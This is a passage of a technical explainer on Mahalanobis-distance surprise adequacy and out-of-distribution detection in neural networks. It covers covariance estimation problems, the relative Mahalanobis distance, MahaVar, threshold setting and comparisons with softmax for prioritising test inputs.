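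A covariance matrix estimated from N vectors has rank at most N − 1, so it has non-zero variance along at most N − 1 perpendicular directions. The matrix depends only on the deviations xᵢ − m, and these add up to zero, so the last deviation follows from the others. With 50 vectors, the matrix has variance along at most 49 of the 64 directions and exactly zero variance along the rest. The class itself may well vary along those remaining directions, but the sample is too small to show it. Since d(x)² divides by the variance along each direction, it would divide by zero here. Such a matrix has no inverse and is called singular.

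LSA has the same problem because its Gaussian bumps also depend on the covariance matrix. In SciPy, the Python library that Kim and colleagues used, each bump has the form

K(x − xᵢ) ∝ exp(−(x − xᵢ)ᵀ S⁻¹ (x − xᵢ) / (2h²))

where h sets the width. The exponent contains the squared Mahalanobis distance between the new vector and one training vector. LSA therefore needs S⁻¹ just as MDSA does, and kernel density estimation stops when it can't compute one.

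A neuron that never fires, or two neurons that always move together, will make the covariance matrix singular however many training inputs there are. If two neurons move together almost perfectly, the matrix is nearly singular, and rounding errors can be larger than its smallest variances. Kim and colleagues note that LSA did not work at all on ImageNet with their default filter for low-variance neurons.

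MDSA programs often return a number even when the covariance matrix is singular. Weiss and Tonella fit MDSA with an estimator from scikit-learn, presumably the default one. According to its reference page, scikit-learn's *EmpiricalCovariance*, that estimator stores a pseudo-inverse. Like an ordinary inverse, the pseudo-inverse has 1/λᵢ along each direction with non-zero variance λᵢ, but it has 0 along the rest. In an earlier release, the code in *_empirical_covariance.py*, by Gramfort, Varoquaux and Fritsch, always computes the pseudo-inverse, so a singular matrix causes no error. The program warns the user only if there is a single training vector.

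The pseudo-inverse can make a distant point look normal. In the running example, class A has mean (0, 0) and true covariance diag(4, 1), so Q = (0, 3) has a distance of 3. Suppose the user has only two training vectors from A, (−2, 0) and (2, 0). The estimated mean is still (0, 0), but the estimated covariance is diag(4, 0), and its pseudo-inverse is diag(0.25, 0). Q now has a distance of 0, the most normal score possible, because it differs from the mean only in the second coordinate, where the training vectors don't vary. The pseudo-inverse gives such directions no weight, although the Mahalanobis distance should give them the most.

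Kim and colleagues don't explain how they inverted the singular matrices on CIFAR-100, so the 0.64 could come from a pseudo-inverse or from rounding errors. Either way, returning an answer doesn't make MDSA stable, and without a crash the user may not notice that the fit has failed.

The average squared distance of a class's own training vectors can show whether the covariance matrix is singular. This average is normally exactly n, the number of neurons. When the program uses a pseudo-inverse, it equals the rank of the matrix, so an average of 49 for a layer of 64 neurons means the matrix is singular.

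### The bias that remains when the inverse exists

More vectors than neurons usually make the matrix invertible, but the estimate can still be poor. A small sample makes some directions look narrower than they are, and inversion gives those directions the largest weights. For Gaussian data, the expected squared distance of a new input from the same class is

E[d(x)²] = n(N + 1) / (N − n − 2)

provided that N is greater than n + 2. With the true mean and covariance it would be n. The error in the mean contributes only a factor of (N + 1)/N, and the rest comes from inverting S.

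This version applies when S divides by N, as it does here and in scikit-learn. Many programs divide by N − 1 instead, which gives

E[d(x)²] = n(N + 1)(N − 1) / (N(N − n − 2))

For 64 neurons and 500 vectors, both formulas give about 74. For 80 vectors, the first gives about 370 and the second about 366, although the correct value is 64. Here are the values of the first formula for the CIFAR-100 samples, next to the rank correlations that Kim and colleagues found:

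| Sample | Vectors per class | Expected squared distance | MDSA correlation | LSA correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 50 | No inverse | 0.64 | Failed |
| 30% | 150 | 115 | 0.96 | 0.95 |
| 50% | 250 | 87 | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| 70% | 350 | 79 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| All | 500 | 74 | 1 | 1 |

At 30%, the squared distances are nearly twice what they should be, but the ranking is almost unchanged. The classes are about the same size, so the bias inflates all their distances by a similar amount.

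Unequal class sizes are a bigger problem. If one class has 500 training vectors and another has 80, a typical new input has a distance of about 8.6 in the first class and 19.2 in the second. A tester who labels the inputs with the highest MDSA first would mostly get ordinary members of the smaller class.

For Gaussian data, the average squared distance is roughly 11% too high with ten vectors per neuron and twice as high as it should be with two. For the MNIST layer with 1,600 neurons and 6,000 images per class, it would be about 36% too high.

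### Remedies and what they cost

The simplest remedy is a tied covariance, which pools the deviations from all classes. The 10% sample of CIFAR-100 has 5,000 vectors, and subtracting 100 class means leaves a rank of up to 4,900, far more than the 64 needed. If the classes share one Gaussian shape, the expected squared distance is about 67.5, which is closer to 64 than separate matrices get with all the training data. If the classes have different shapes, a tied covariance introduces an error that more data will not correct.

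Shrinkage keeps a separate matrix for each class but pulls it towards a sphere:

S′ = (1 − α)S + αvI

where v is the average variance of the neurons, I is the identity matrix, and α lies between 0 and 1. This raises the smallest variances and lowers the largest. The Ledoit–Wolf method estimates the α that minimises the expected squared error of the matrix, so the user doesn't have to choose it. scikit-learn offers this method as an alternative to its default estimator.

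Ledoit–Wolf shrinkage is designed to estimate the covariance matrix accurately, which does not guarantee an accurate inverse or a good ranking of inputs by distance. Shrinkage also reduces the weight of low-variance directions, which could hurt detection in models that rely on them. Shrinking towards the tied covariance instead of a sphere would at least preserve the correlations the classes share.

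Another option is to add a small constant ε to every diagonal entry. Weiss and Tonella do this for LSA, choosing ε automatically. skfolio's *squared_mahalanobis_dist*, a function from a finance library, has a default constant of 10⁻¹² times the average variance. Such a tiny constant prevents a crash, but it gives enormous weight to any direction missing from the sample. With the two training vectors from class A, the remedies give these distances:

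| Method | P = (−4, 0) | Q = (0, 3) |
|---|---|---|
| True covariance | 2.00 | 3.00 |
| Pseudo-inverse | 2.00 | 0 |
| ε = 0.01 | 2.00 | 30.0 |
| ε = 10⁻¹² × average variance | 2.00 | 2.1 million |
| Shrinkage, α = 0.1 | 2.05 | 6.71 |
| Shrinkage, α = 0.5 | 2.31 | 3.00 |

The exact match in the last row is a coincidence. Two vectors contain no information about A's spread along the second axis, so Q's score depends entirely on the remedy.

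The user can lower n directly by filtering out low-variance neurons or by keeping only the main directions from principal component analysis. The second method amounts to using a pseudo-inverse with a higher cut-off. If the user chooses the directions from all classes together, the covariance matrix of a small class can still be singular.

Streaming estimation updates the mean and covariance after each input and then discards the activation vector, so memory use does not grow with the number of inputs, N. Weiss and Tonella mention this option but consider it unnecessary for many real systems. Apart from rounding, streaming produces the same covariance matrix as storing all the vectors, so it does not fix a singular matrix. It also does not reduce the time spent running the network.

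With many classes, even the covariance matrices can take too much memory. For ImageNet's 1.28 million training images and a layer of 2,048 neurons, the activation vectors take about 10.5 GB at 32-bit precision. One tied matrix takes 17 MB, but 1,000 separate matrices take about 17 GB. If the classes are equally large, separate matrices need more memory than the vectors exactly when the layer has more neurons than each class has vectors, and the matrices are then also singular.

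When every safeguard fails, dnn-tip sets the LSA score to 0. This keeps the program running but can hide the failure. On MNIST, Kim and colleagues used an LSA range of −180 to 2,000, where a score of 0 would make an input look familiar.

### When the training data are unavailable

All these methods need the training data, which may be private or copyrighted. *DANDI* (Kim and Yoo, 2025) uses synthetic images instead. It prompts the image generator Stable Diffusion for "a real image of" each class, runs the results through the network, and fits LSA to the activations. The resulting scores had a rank correlation with ordinary LSA scores of 0.881 on CIFAR-10 and 0.852 on 15 ImageNet classes. In the 2023 article, a random 10% of the real training data gave a higher correlation on CIFAR-10, 0.95, so synthetic images are mainly useful when no real ones are available.

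Kim and Yoo did not test MDSA, but they also had singular covariance matrices. They used principal component analysis to reduce the activation vectors to 512 values for CIFAR-10 and 1,024 for ImageNet. For MDSA, a generator could solve the rank problem by supplying enough images per class.

But the synthetic images may not vary in the same way as the training data. The CIFAR-10 network classified 82.6% of them correctly, compared with 77.1% of the real test images, which suggests that the synthetic images are easier and perhaps more typical. A covariance matrix fitted to them could underestimate the variance of real data and make ordinary inputs look surprising. The prompt can also fail to match the dataset's definition of a class. For example, CIFAR-10's truck class excludes pickups, but a prompt for "a truck" may produce them.

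A simpler solution is for the network's owner to publish the class means and covariance matrices along with the network. A tester can then compute MDSA without the training images. LSA and DSA need the individual activation vectors, so they have no equally compact substitute for those images.

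## Turning distances into a score and a threshold

Once the means and covariance matrices are fitted, each new input has a distance to every class. The user has to reduce these distances to a single score and choose the threshold above which to flag the input. Testers usually take the distance to the predicted class, while OOD researchers take the smallest distance to any class. Newer scores also use the distances to the other classes.

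### Predicted class or nearest class

Both scores here use the tied covariance diag(2.5, 2.5) from the running example, so they differ only in this choice. Class A has mean (0, 0), class B has mean (6, 0), and a new input R has activation vector (5, 0). Its squared distance is 25/2.5 = 10 from A and 1/2.5 = 0.4 from B. If the network predicts B, both scores are 0.4. If it predicts A, the predicted-class score rises to 10 and a tester would select R, but the nearest-class score stays at 0.4 and the OOD detector classifies R as in-distribution.

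With a tied covariance, the two scores can differ only when the network predicts a class other than the nearest one. If ĉ is the predicted class, the difference is

gap(x) = d_ĉ(x)² − min over c of d_c(x)²

The gap is never negative, and is zero when the predicted class is the nearest. If the classes are Gaussian and equally large, half the gap is the log odds of the nearest class over the predicted one. For R with prediction A, half the gap is 4.8, so the Gaussian model gives B a probability of 99.2%. The predicted-class score is therefore the nearest-class score plus a penalty for a prediction that is unlikely under the Gaussian model.

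The network is often wrong in such disagreements. Lee and colleagues found the two rules about equally accurate, so suppose each is right on 95% of the test inputs. At most one rule can be right when they disagree, and since they are equally accurate overall, each is right in the same number of disagreements. The network is therefore wrong in at least half of the disagreements, compared with 5% of all inputs.

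The penalty does not help detect errors on which the two rules agree. If an input from class B has the vector (2, 0), the network and the nearest-class rule will probably both assign it to A, and both scores will be 1.6, which is not unusual.

Testers have another reason to use the predicted class instead of the nearest one. Per-class MDSA gives each class its own covariance matrix, so a class with large variances is close to almost every point. If B's covariance were diag(100, 100), P = (−4, 0) would be at distance 1 from B and 2 from A, although A's density at P would be about 11 times higher. Choosing the smallest distance makes more sense when all classes share one covariance matrix.

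### Why the smallest distance is not quite a density

Lee and colleagues write that their score corresponds to measuring the log of the probability density. This is true of the nearest class's density, apart from a constant and a factor of ½. But the density of normal inputs as a whole is a mixture of all the classes. If a share π_c of the inputs belongs to class c, then

log p(x) = log Σ_c π_c exp(−½ d_c(x)²) + constant

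The nearest-class score keeps only the largest exponential and ignores the shares. With C equally large classes, the sum of the exponentials is between 1 and C times the largest one, so replacing the sum with its largest term changes the log density by at most log C, which is 2.3 for ten classes and 6.9 for 1,000. The error is close to zero when one class is much nearer than the rest and reaches log C only when all classes are equally far away.

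In the running example, Q = (0, 3) and the midpoint between the classes, (3, 0), both have a nearest-class squared distance of 3.6. The mixture density is almost exactly twice as high at the midpoint, because the midpoint is equally near to both classes while Q is near only one. The nearby point (3, 0.5) has a squared distance of 3.7, so it is more unusual than Q by nearest-class distance, even though its mixture density is 1.9 times Q's.

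This contradicts a theorem that Ray published in 2026. The theorem assumes Gaussian classes with a tied covariance and OOD inputs with constant density. Under these assumptions, the best possible test thresholds the mixture density. Ray then claims that the smallest squared distance is a monotone transform of the log density, so both always rank inputs in the same order, and concludes that the nearest-class detector is optimal. But the proof shows only that the two quantities stay within log C of each other, up to a constant. This bound allows reversals like the one above, so the conclusion does not follow.

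The proof also drops the class shares from its bounds. If the classes are equally large, this only shifts the constant, but if some are rare, the error can exceed log C. Ray also applies the theorem to vectors scaled to unit length. These vectors lie on a sphere, but a Gaussian with an invertible covariance matrix spreads over the whole space, so the theorem's assumptions cannot hold exactly. A correct version is that the nearest-class score is approximately optimal when the classes are well separated and similar in size and OOD inputs have no preferred location.

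The approximation seems good enough in practice. *Provable Guarantees for Understanding Out-of-distribution Detection* proposes a score called GEM, which uses the full sum over classes, and compares it with the nearest-class score on a Wide ResNet. The results, in percent, are averages over six OOD datasets:

| Normal data | Score | AUROC | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Nearest class | 93.24 | 36.96 |
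| CIFAR-10 | GEM | 93.23 | 37.21 |
| CIFAR-100 | Nearest class | 82.70 | 57.01 |
| CIFAR-100 | GEM | 82.67 | 57.03 |

In the paper's main result, GEM lowers FPR95 on CIFAR-100 by 16.57 points compared with the energy score, which sums the exponentials of the network's raw class scores. The older nearest-class score achieves the same improvement, so the improvement comes from the Mahalanobis distance rather than from GEM's sum over classes.

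The mixture density may be worth using when class sizes are very unequal. The paper describes a version of GEM with class weights. *Energy Correction Model in the Feature Space for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2024) starts from the same weighted mixture, using each class's share of the training data as its weight, and then adds a learned correction. With these weights, a vector near a rare class counts as less typical than one equally near a common class. This suits a detector of unusual inputs, but it could produce more false alarms on the rare class.

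### The relative Mahalanobis distance

Neither score works well when OOD inputs resemble the training data. Ren, Fort and colleagues (2021) investigated why in *A Simple Fix to Mahalanobis Distance for Improving Near-OOD Detection*, using a network trained on CIFAR-100, with CIFAR-10 as the OOD data. They split the squared distance into contributions from each eigenvector of the tied covariance. OOD images had clearly larger distances than normal images along the 120 directions with the highest variance, but the remaining directions contributed about the same for both. Those contributions were large, and their random variation hid the difference along the top 120.

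Their solution is to compare two explanations of an input. One is a Gaussian for class c, with mean m_c and tied covariance S. The other is a single Gaussian fitted to all the training vectors regardless of class, with mean m and covariance S₀. The log of the ratio of their densities is

log p_c(x) − log p₀(x) = −½ (d_c(x)² − d₀(x)²) + constant

where d₀ is the distance under the all-data Gaussian. Dropping the constant and the factor of −½ gives the relative Mahalanobis distance:

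RMD(x) = min over c of d_c(x)² − d₀(x)²

A high value means that the input fits no class well compared with how well it fits the training data as a whole. In the running example, the all-data Gaussian has mean (3, 0) and covariance diag(11.5, 2.5), which gives:

| Point | Nearest-class squared distance | All-data squared distance | Relative score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A's mean, (0, 0) | 0 | 0.78 | −0.78 |
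| P = (−4, 0) | 6.4 | 4.26 | 2.14 |
| Q = (0, 3) | 3.6 | 4.38 | −0.78 |
| Midpoint, (3, 0) | 3.6 | 0 | 3.60 |
| (0, 30) | 360 | 360.78 | −0.78 |

The midpoint now has the highest score, because it lies at the centre of all the data but belongs to neither class. An unfamiliar object that shares features with two known ones might fall there. But (0, 30), which is about 19 standard deviations from A, gets the same score as A's mean. The second axis does not separate the classes, so both Gaussians have the same variance along it and its contributions to the two distances cancel.

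### What the relative score cannot see

This cancellation happens in every network with more neurons in the chosen layer than classes. The all-data covariance is the tied covariance plus the spread of the class means:

S₀ = S + B, where B = Σ_c π_c (m_c − m)(m_c − m)ᵀ

The weighted deviations π_c(m_c − m) add up to zero, so the last one follows from the others and B has rank at most C − 1. Now choose coordinates centred on m in which S is the identity matrix and B is diagonal, with entries bᵢ. If yᵢ is the input's position along direction i and μ_cᵢ is the position of class c's mean, then

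d_c(x)² − d₀(x)² = Σᵢ [ (yᵢ − μ_cᵢ)² − yᵢ²/(1 + bᵢ) ]

When bᵢ is zero, all the class means lie at 0 along that direction, and the term becomes yᵢ² − yᵢ² = 0. The score therefore depends only on the directions with a positive bᵢ, of which there are at most C − 1. Along each of these, yᵢ² has weight bᵢ/(1 + bᵢ), which is small if the classes barely differ and close to 1 if they are far apart.

For ten classes and a layer of 512 neurons, the relative score depends on at most nine directions, because at least 503 cancel exactly. For CIFAR-100 the limit is 99, fairly close to the 120 useful directions that Ren and colleagues found. However, they counted eigenvectors of S, so the two sets of directions need not match. With the 1,000 classes of ImageNet and a layer of 768 neurons, all 768 directions may affect the score.

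Whether the cancellation helps depends on the OOD inputs. Ren and colleagues illustrate the benefit with simulated vectors of 1,024 values, each with a standard deviation of 0.25. Along the first direction, two normal classes have means of −1 and 1, and the OOD inputs are centred on −3 and 3. The nearest-class score has an AUROC of 83.13% because noise in the 1,023 irrelevant directions obscures the difference in the first. The relative score removes that noise and reaches 100%.

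However, the OOD inputs in this simulation differ from the normal ones along the direction that the relative score keeps. If they differed by the same amount along any other direction, the nearest-class score's AUROC would still be about 83%, but the relative score's would fall to about 50%. Inputs that differ along other directions are common if Kamoi and Kobayashi are right that the Mahalanobis distance detects far-OOD inputs through directions the classifier doesn't use.

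*A Bayesian Nonparametric Perspective on Mahalanobis Distance for Out of Distribution Detection* (Linderman, Chen and Linderman, 2025) gives an interpretation that clarifies this trade-off. In its statistical model, every new input has some chance of belonging to an unseen class, and the means of new classes follow the same distribution as the means of known ones. The paper proves that if the known classes are large and compact compared with the data as a whole, half the relative score is close to the log odds that the input belongs to a new class, up to a constant and an error of about log C.

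Under this interpretation, the all-data Gaussian describes new classes of the same kind as the known ones, such as a fox for a classifier of cats and dogs. The vector (0, 30) is equally implausible for a known class and for a new class of this kind, so observing it doesn't change the odds between the two. The relative score is therefore a natural choice for near-OOD inputs but risky for inputs that resemble nothing in the training data.

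### Near-OOD results

Ren and colleagues tested images, bacterial DNA and requests to a chatbot. For DNA, the normal data come from ten classes of bacteria and the OOD data from 60 others. For requests, the OOD data are requests outside the chatbot's scope. These are some of the AUROCs, in percent:

| Network | Normal data / OOD data | Nearest class | Relative | Largest softmax value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
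| Wide ResNet, trained from scratch | CIFAR-100 / CIFAR-10 | 74.91 | 81.01 | 80.14 |
| Wide ResNet, trained from scratch | CIFAR-10 / CIFAR-100 | 88.49 | 89.71 | 89.27 |
| Convolutional network, trained from scratch | DNA | 53.10 | 68.98 | 66.53 |
| Vision transformer, pretrained only | CIFAR-100 / CIFAR-10 | 67.19 | 79.91 | – |
| BERT, pretrained only | Requests | 75.48 | 91.98 | – |
| Vision transformer, fine-tuned | CIFAR-100 / CIFAR-10 | 94.42 | 93.09 | 92.30 |
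| BERT, fine-tuned | Requests | 97.92 | 97.62 | 96.99 |
| BERT, fine-tuned | DNA | 55.87 | 72.04 | 72.02 |

The relative score helps most when the network has not been trained on the task, and fine-tuning removes its advantage on images and requests. Ren and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning deletes the features that do not distinguish the classes, leaving little for the relative score to cancel. For another image model, BiT, their tables list the same two CIFAR-100 AUROCs before and after fine-tuning, 81.37% and 84.60%, probably because of a copying error, so we can't tell from them whether fine-tuning removes the advantage there too.

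In the rows with a softmax result, the relative score beats softmax by only 0.02 to 2.5 points. The small gap makes sense because both scores depend mainly on directions that separate the classes. Much of the relative score's gain over the nearest-class score may therefore come from information already in the softmax output.

Discarding low-variance directions works almost as well as the relative score. On the Wide ResNet trained on CIFAR-100, the nearest-class score reached 79.72% when it used only the 76 directions with the highest variance. But Ren and colleagues chose 76 by trying every possible cut-off on the test data, whereas the relative score needs no cut-off. The all-data Gaussian is useful for comparison, but it scored only 52.88% alone, which makes it nearly worthless as a near-OOD detector.

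The relative score was also more stable during training. For the DNA network trained from scratch, the nearest-class score's AUROC rose to 66.19% early and then fell to 53.10% as the classifier became more accurate, while the relative score's AUROC improved and levelled off. With BERT, however, the nearest-class score briefly reached an AUROC of 77.49% early in fine-tuning, above the relative score's final 72.04%.

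Later studies mostly agree. Janiak and colleagues found that the relative score beat the nearest-class score in most settings on ImageNet, with the largest gains for pretrained models that had not been fine-tuned on ImageNet. *Improving Out-of-Distribution Detection via Dynamic Covariance Calibration* (2025) confirms that the nearest-class score performs poorly on near-OOD images. Its AUROC for a ResNet-18 averaged 68.78% over four comparisons. The paper's method, which adjusts the covariance matrix, raised this average to 79.83% and also improved the relative score.

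### Using the spread of the distances

*MahaVar* rewards inputs whose distances vary a lot from class to class, as those of normal inputs tend to, and it does so without discarding any directions. OOD inputs are often at similar distances from many classes. The score, for which high values mean familiar, is

score(x) = −min over c of d_c(x)² + α · Var_c( d_c(x)² )

The variance is computed over the squared distances of a single input, of which there are C, and α sets its weight. The distances are computed from vectors scaled to unit length, using a tied covariance.

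Suppose there are four classes and α = 0.05. A normal input has squared distances of 10, 50, 50 and 50, with a variance of 300, so its score is −10 + 0.05 × 300 = 5. An OOD input has squared distances of 10, 20, 30 and 40, with a variance of 125, so its score is −10 + 0.05 × 125 = −3.75. The nearest-class score doesn't distinguish the two inputs, because each is at a squared distance of 10 from its nearest class.

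With a tied covariance and equally large classes, each squared distance is a term shared by all the classes minus twice the raw score that the Gaussian classifier gives that class. The shared term does not affect the variance of these distances across classes, which is four times the variance of the raw scores. The variance term therefore measures how unevenly the Gaussian model scores the classes. Like the relative score, it depends on at most C − 1 directions, but *MahaVar* also keeps the ordinary distance, so the vector (0, 30) would still get a very low score.

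The variance term can also raise the score of an input that moves away from all the classes. If the input moves along a direction that separates the classes, the differences between its raw scores grow, and the variance term can rise faster than the nearest-class term falls. In the running example with α = 0.05 and no scaling, the mean of class A scores 2.6 and P scores 7.7, so P looks more normal than the centre of its own class. Scaling vectors to unit length limits this effect, and a small α limits it further.

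These are the average results in percent, over three classifiers and five OOD datasets for ImageNet and over six OOD datasets for the others:

| Normal data | Score | AUROC | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | Nearest class | 80.24 | 62.86 |
| ImageNet | Nearest class plus variance, not scaled | 86.76 | 52.33 |
| ImageNet | Nearest class, unit length | 87.75 | 47.42 |
| ImageNet | *MahaVar* | 88.64 | 44.74 |
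| ImageNet | Variance alone | 59.91 | 88.90 |
| CIFAR-10 | Nearest class, unit length | 90.80 | 49.64 |
| CIFAR-10 | *MahaVar* | 91.12 | 45.56 |
| CIFAR-100 | Nearest class, unit length | 82.75 | 70.33 |
| CIFAR-100 | *MahaVar* | 83.80 | 68.03 |

Most of the improvement on ImageNet comes from scaling. Adding the variance, which is a poor detector by itself, raises AUROC by about another 0.9 points. This gain was about 1.2 points for ResNet-50 and Swin-B, whose layers have more neurons than there are classes, but only 0.3 for ViT-B, which has 768 neurons for 1,000 classes. *MahaVar* recommends the method for layers with at least about as many neurons as classes. This recommendation fits the paper's theory but is based on only three classifiers.

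Choosing α requires examples of OOD inputs. The best values for the three ImageNet classifiers were between 0.05 and 0.1, and raising α from 0.05 to 0.2 on ResNet-50 cut the validation AUROC from 92.75% to 89.30%. The validation images came from OpenImage-O, which is also one of the five test datasets, so the results on that dataset may be slightly inflated. A version based on a ratio instead of a sum needs no α and did slightly better on ResNet-50, with an FPR95 of 39.96% compared with 41.27%. The main comparison leaves out the relative Mahalanobis distance, the most obvious alternative that uses information beyond the nearest class.

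### Setting the threshold

Testers can often do without a threshold. If they can label 500 inputs, they label the 500 with the highest scores. But a deployed detector has to classify each input as it arrives, so it needs a threshold fixed in advance.

The usual method needs only normal inputs:

1. Set aside M normal inputs that played no part in training the network, fitting the score or choosing its settings.
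2. Compute the final score for each of them, after any scaling or combining of layers, with high values meaning unusual.
3. Choose an acceptable false-alarm rate a.
4. Sort the scores from lowest to highest and take the one at position k = (1 − a)(M + 1), rounded up, as the threshold.
5. Flag every new input that scores higher.

With 1,000 held-out inputs and a false-alarm rate of 5%, k is 951. If a new input comes from the same distribution as the held-out ones, its score is equally likely to take any of the 1,001 places in the combined ranking. It exceeds the threshold in 50 of them, so the chance of a false alarm is 50/1,001, or just under 5%. The calculation holds for any score, whether or not the activation vectors are Gaussian.

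The guarantee is an average over possible held-out sets. The true false-alarm rate of a particular threshold typically differs from 5% by about 2 percentage points with 100 held-out inputs, 0.7 with 1,000, and 0.2 with 10,000. Lower target rates require more data. A rate of 0.1% requires at least 999 held-out inputs, and with exactly 999 the threshold is the highest of their scores.

Training inputs can't replace held-out inputs for setting the threshold, because the network and the covariance matrix were fitted to them, which makes their distances too small. The guarantee on the false-alarm rate also fails if the normal inputs change after the threshold is set, for example when a camera gets a new lens. A single threshold can also produce far more false alarms for some classes than for others. Setting a threshold for each predicted class would even this out, but with 50 held-out images per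 class, the false-alarm rate can only be adjusted in steps of about 2 percentage points.

A chi-square distribution gives a threshold without held-out data, but this threshold can fail when activations are heavy-tailed, and even when every class is exactly Gaussian. For a layer of 64 neurons, the threshold that should flag 5% of normal inputs is a squared distance of about 84. Estimating a class's mean and covariance from 500 vectors inflates the distances of new inputs, so about 23% of normal inputs from that class exceed this threshold. The relative score and *MahaVar* do not follow a chi-square distribution, so their thresholds cannot be set this way.

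### How many alarms to expect

Researchers usually set the threshold so that 95% of normal inputs pass. This makes detectors easy to compare, but a 5% false-alarm rate can be unmanageable in use. A camera recording 30 frames per second produces 108,000 frames an hour, so a 5% rate would mean 5,400 false alarms. Many would come in long runs because neighbouring frames look alike, but they would still add up to about three minutes of every hour.

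The problem is worse when OOD inputs are rare. Suppose a service receives a million images a day, of which 1,000 are OOD, and its detector has *MahaVar*'s average FPR95 on ImageNet, 44.74%. It would catch about 553 of the OOD images and raise 49,950 false alarms, so about one alarm in 91 would be genuine. At 30 seconds per alarm, checking a day's alarms would take a person about 420 hours.

To get about 100 false alarms a day, the service would need a false-alarm rate of 0.01% and at least 9,999 held-out normal images to set the threshold. The detector would also catch fewer OOD images. How many fewer can't be determined from FPR95, because two detectors with the same FPR95 can have very different detection rates at a 0.01% false-alarm rate. Anyone planning to use such a strict threshold should measure the detection rate there.

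## Using the score to select and judge test inputs

A tester can use MDSA to decide which inputs people should label first, to choose data for retraining, or to measure a test set by the range of distances it covers. All three uses assume that a network is more likely to fail on inputs unlike its training data. That is often true, but the largest softmax value is usually better for finding wrong answers and takes almost no computation.

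### Deciding which images to label

In their 2020 study at Hyundai, Kim and colleagues estimate from public prices that labelling every pixel in one second of road video costs about $300 to $600. Each of the 24 frames has five to ten segments, and three people label each segment.

Kim and colleagues tested whether MDSA could identify images that didn't need labels. They used 16,549 training images and 2,186 test images from fisheye cameras on a car, all with hand-drawn labels in 12 classes. Processing every pixel would have taken too long, so they sampled:

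1. Pick 10,000 training images at random and sample 100 pixels of each class from each image. This gives between 265,000 and a million activation vectors per class.
2. Keep 10,000 of these vectors per class, and fit a mean and covariance matrix to them.
3. For a new image, sample 1,000 pixels from each class that the network predicts, and compute their distances.
4. Average the distances within each class to get the image's score for that class.

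They measured segmentation quality by intersection over union (IoU), the area where the predicted and labelled segments overlap divided by the total area that the two cover. If each segment has 100 pixels and they share 80, the IoU is 80/120, or 0.67. A useful surprise score should have a negative rank correlation with IoU:

| Class | Test images | LSA and IoU | MDSA and IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Void (area outside the road) | 1,058 | −0.214 | −0.224 |
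| Lanes | 2,169 | −0.500 | −0.456 |
| Road markers | 1,022 | −0.592 | −0.608 |
| Road | 2,186 | −0.715 | −0.718 |
| Vehicles | 972 | −0.639 | −0.556 |

The weak result for void is unsurprising, because that class contains everything beside the road and has no consistent appearance. For the other classes, the correlations are moderate to strong. MDSA was noticeably worse than LSA at predicting IoU for vehicles, even though the two scores ranked the images almost identically.

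The images with the highest MDSA tended to show complex shadows, several vehicles or bright headlights at night, while those with the lowest mostly showed empty road. An engineer could use this to plan what to film next before anyone labels any images.

Kim and colleagues then simulated skipping the labelling of images with the lowest MDSA and accepting the network's output for them as correct. When they skipped up to half of the images, fewer than 5% of the skipped ones had an IoU below 0.5 for vehicles, lanes or road markers. A team that skipped half of 1,000 images would label 500 and wrongly accept fewer than 25.

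This is the basis for the claim that MDSA can save up to 50% of the labelling cost, but an IoU of 0.5 is a lenient threshold, and more of the skipped images fail stricter ones. Kim and colleagues also don't compare MDSA with skipping images at random. If only 6% of all the images had an IoU below 0.5, random skipping would do nearly as well. The correlations suggest that MDSA does better than random skipping, but they don't show how much of the saving is due to MDSA.

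### Comparing MDSA with softmax

The Hyundai study didn't test whether the network's own softmax values would have worked as well. Weiss and Tonella made this comparison in 2022 for ordinary classifiers. They trained 100 networks for each of four tasks: MNIST, Fashion-MNIST (photos of clothing), CIFAR-10, and IMDB film reviews that the network classifies as positive or negative. They then compared 39 ways of ordering the test inputs.

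The experiments used each original test set and a larger one that added corrupted inputs, such as blurred images and reviews with typing errors. They left out adversarial examples because these would favour softmax scores. An attack usually changes an input just enough to flip the prediction, which leaves the top softmax values close together and makes the input easy to detect from those scores.

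These are the average APFDs, in percent. Per-class MMDSA splits each predicted class into clusters.

| Test set | Per-class MDSA | Per-class MMDSA | DSA | Largest softmax value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 89.9 | 79.9 | 92.5 | 98.2 |
| MNIST with corrupted images | 68.6 | 66.3 | 69.7 | 88.1 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 64.3 | 56.2 | 76.7 | 86.4 |
| Fashion-MNIST with corrupted images | 64.3 | 63.9 | 71.5 | 72.3 |
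| CIFAR-10 | 56.1 | 51.4 | 61.2 | 70.8 |
| CIFAR-10 with corrupted images | 53.0 | 48.9 | 57.9 | 68.8 |
| IMDB | 65.8 | 60.4 | 66.2 | 73.5 |
| IMDB with corrupted reviews | 64.1 | 60.8 | 65.2 | 68.9 |

Ranking inputs by their largest softmax value worked best on all eight test sets. Among MNIST's 10,000 test images, misclassified images had an average position of about 1,010 with MDSA and 180 with softmax. On CIFAR-10, the averages were about 4,390 and 2,920, compared with 5,000 for a random order.

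The CIFAR-10 figures look low partly because the networks misclassify about 31% of the images, which limits APFD to about 85%. Converting APFD to AUROC removes this effect and gives roughly 59% for MDSA and 80% for softmax, so MDSA is still much worse. On MNIST, the AUROC is about 90% for MDSA and 99% for softmax.

On the corrupted inputs, MDSA's deficit on MNIST grew from about 8 points to 19, although these inputs are unusual and MDSA might be expected to do better on them. The likely reason is that the networks still classified most of the corrupted digits correctly, with an accuracy of about 94% on the larger set. MDSA puts unusual digits early in its order even when the network classifies them correctly, which pushes the errors back. On Fashion-MNIST the deficit shrank from 22 points to 8, but only because softmax got worse.

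Splitting classes into clusters lowered the APFD on every test set. Too little data per cluster could explain this, at least on MNIST. MNIST has about 6,000 training images per class, so even four equal clusters would have only about 1,500 images each. That is fewer than the 1,600 neurons, so their covariance matrices would be singular.

The comparison covers only classifiers, because networks that predict a quantity have no softmax values.

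### Why a wrong answer can look normal

MDSA measures how typical an input is of its predicted class, but an input can be fairly typical of one class and still belong to another. In the running example, suppose that both classes really have the tied covariance, diag(2.5, 2.5), and are equally common, so the classifier switches from A to B at x₁ = 3. Compare P = (−4, 0) with a new input T = (2.7, 0):

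| Input | MDSA | Softmax value for class A | Chance that the input belongs to B |
|---|---|---|---|
| P = (−4, 0) | 2.53 | more than 99.9% | less than 0.1% |
| T = (2.7, 0) | 1.71 | 67% | 33% |

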